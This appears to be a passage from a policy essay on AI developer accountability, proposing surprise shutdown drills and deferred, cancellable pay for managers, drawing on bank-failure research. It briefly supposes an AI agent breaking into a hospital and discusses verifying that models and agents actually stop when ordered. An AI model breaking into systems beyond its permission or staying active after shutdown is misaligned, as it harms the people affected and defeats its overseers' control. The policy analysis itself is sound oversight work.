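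A duty to prove that a system can be shut down does not require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An examiner can ask the developer, without warning, to stop a model and its agents, then check whether anything is still running. The evidence that this duty would be useful comes from single cases, such as OpenAI's slow shutdown in July and Silicon Valley Bank's failure to test whether it could borrow from the Fed. No study has shown that such drills reduce AI accidents. The drills should begin with an ambiguous alert, like the one that OpenAI's staff let pass in June.

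Making decision-makers bear losses personally has better historical support. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies a nineteenth-century change in marriage law that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. New England banks whose managers had married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more heavily and broke lending rules more often than similar banks whose managers had married earlier. This comparison is stronger evidence than a survey of managers' opinions.

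Losses at the end of a career may come too late, though. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They lost a great deal when the firms collapsed, but kept that money. A developer could hold back part of its managers' pay for several years and cancel it if they ignored a serious alert or concealed a breach. Casar's resolution would take back executives' gains, but it covers financial collapse. It would not reach the managers of a profitable developer whose agent broke into a hospital, even though their caution matters most in preventing such an accident.
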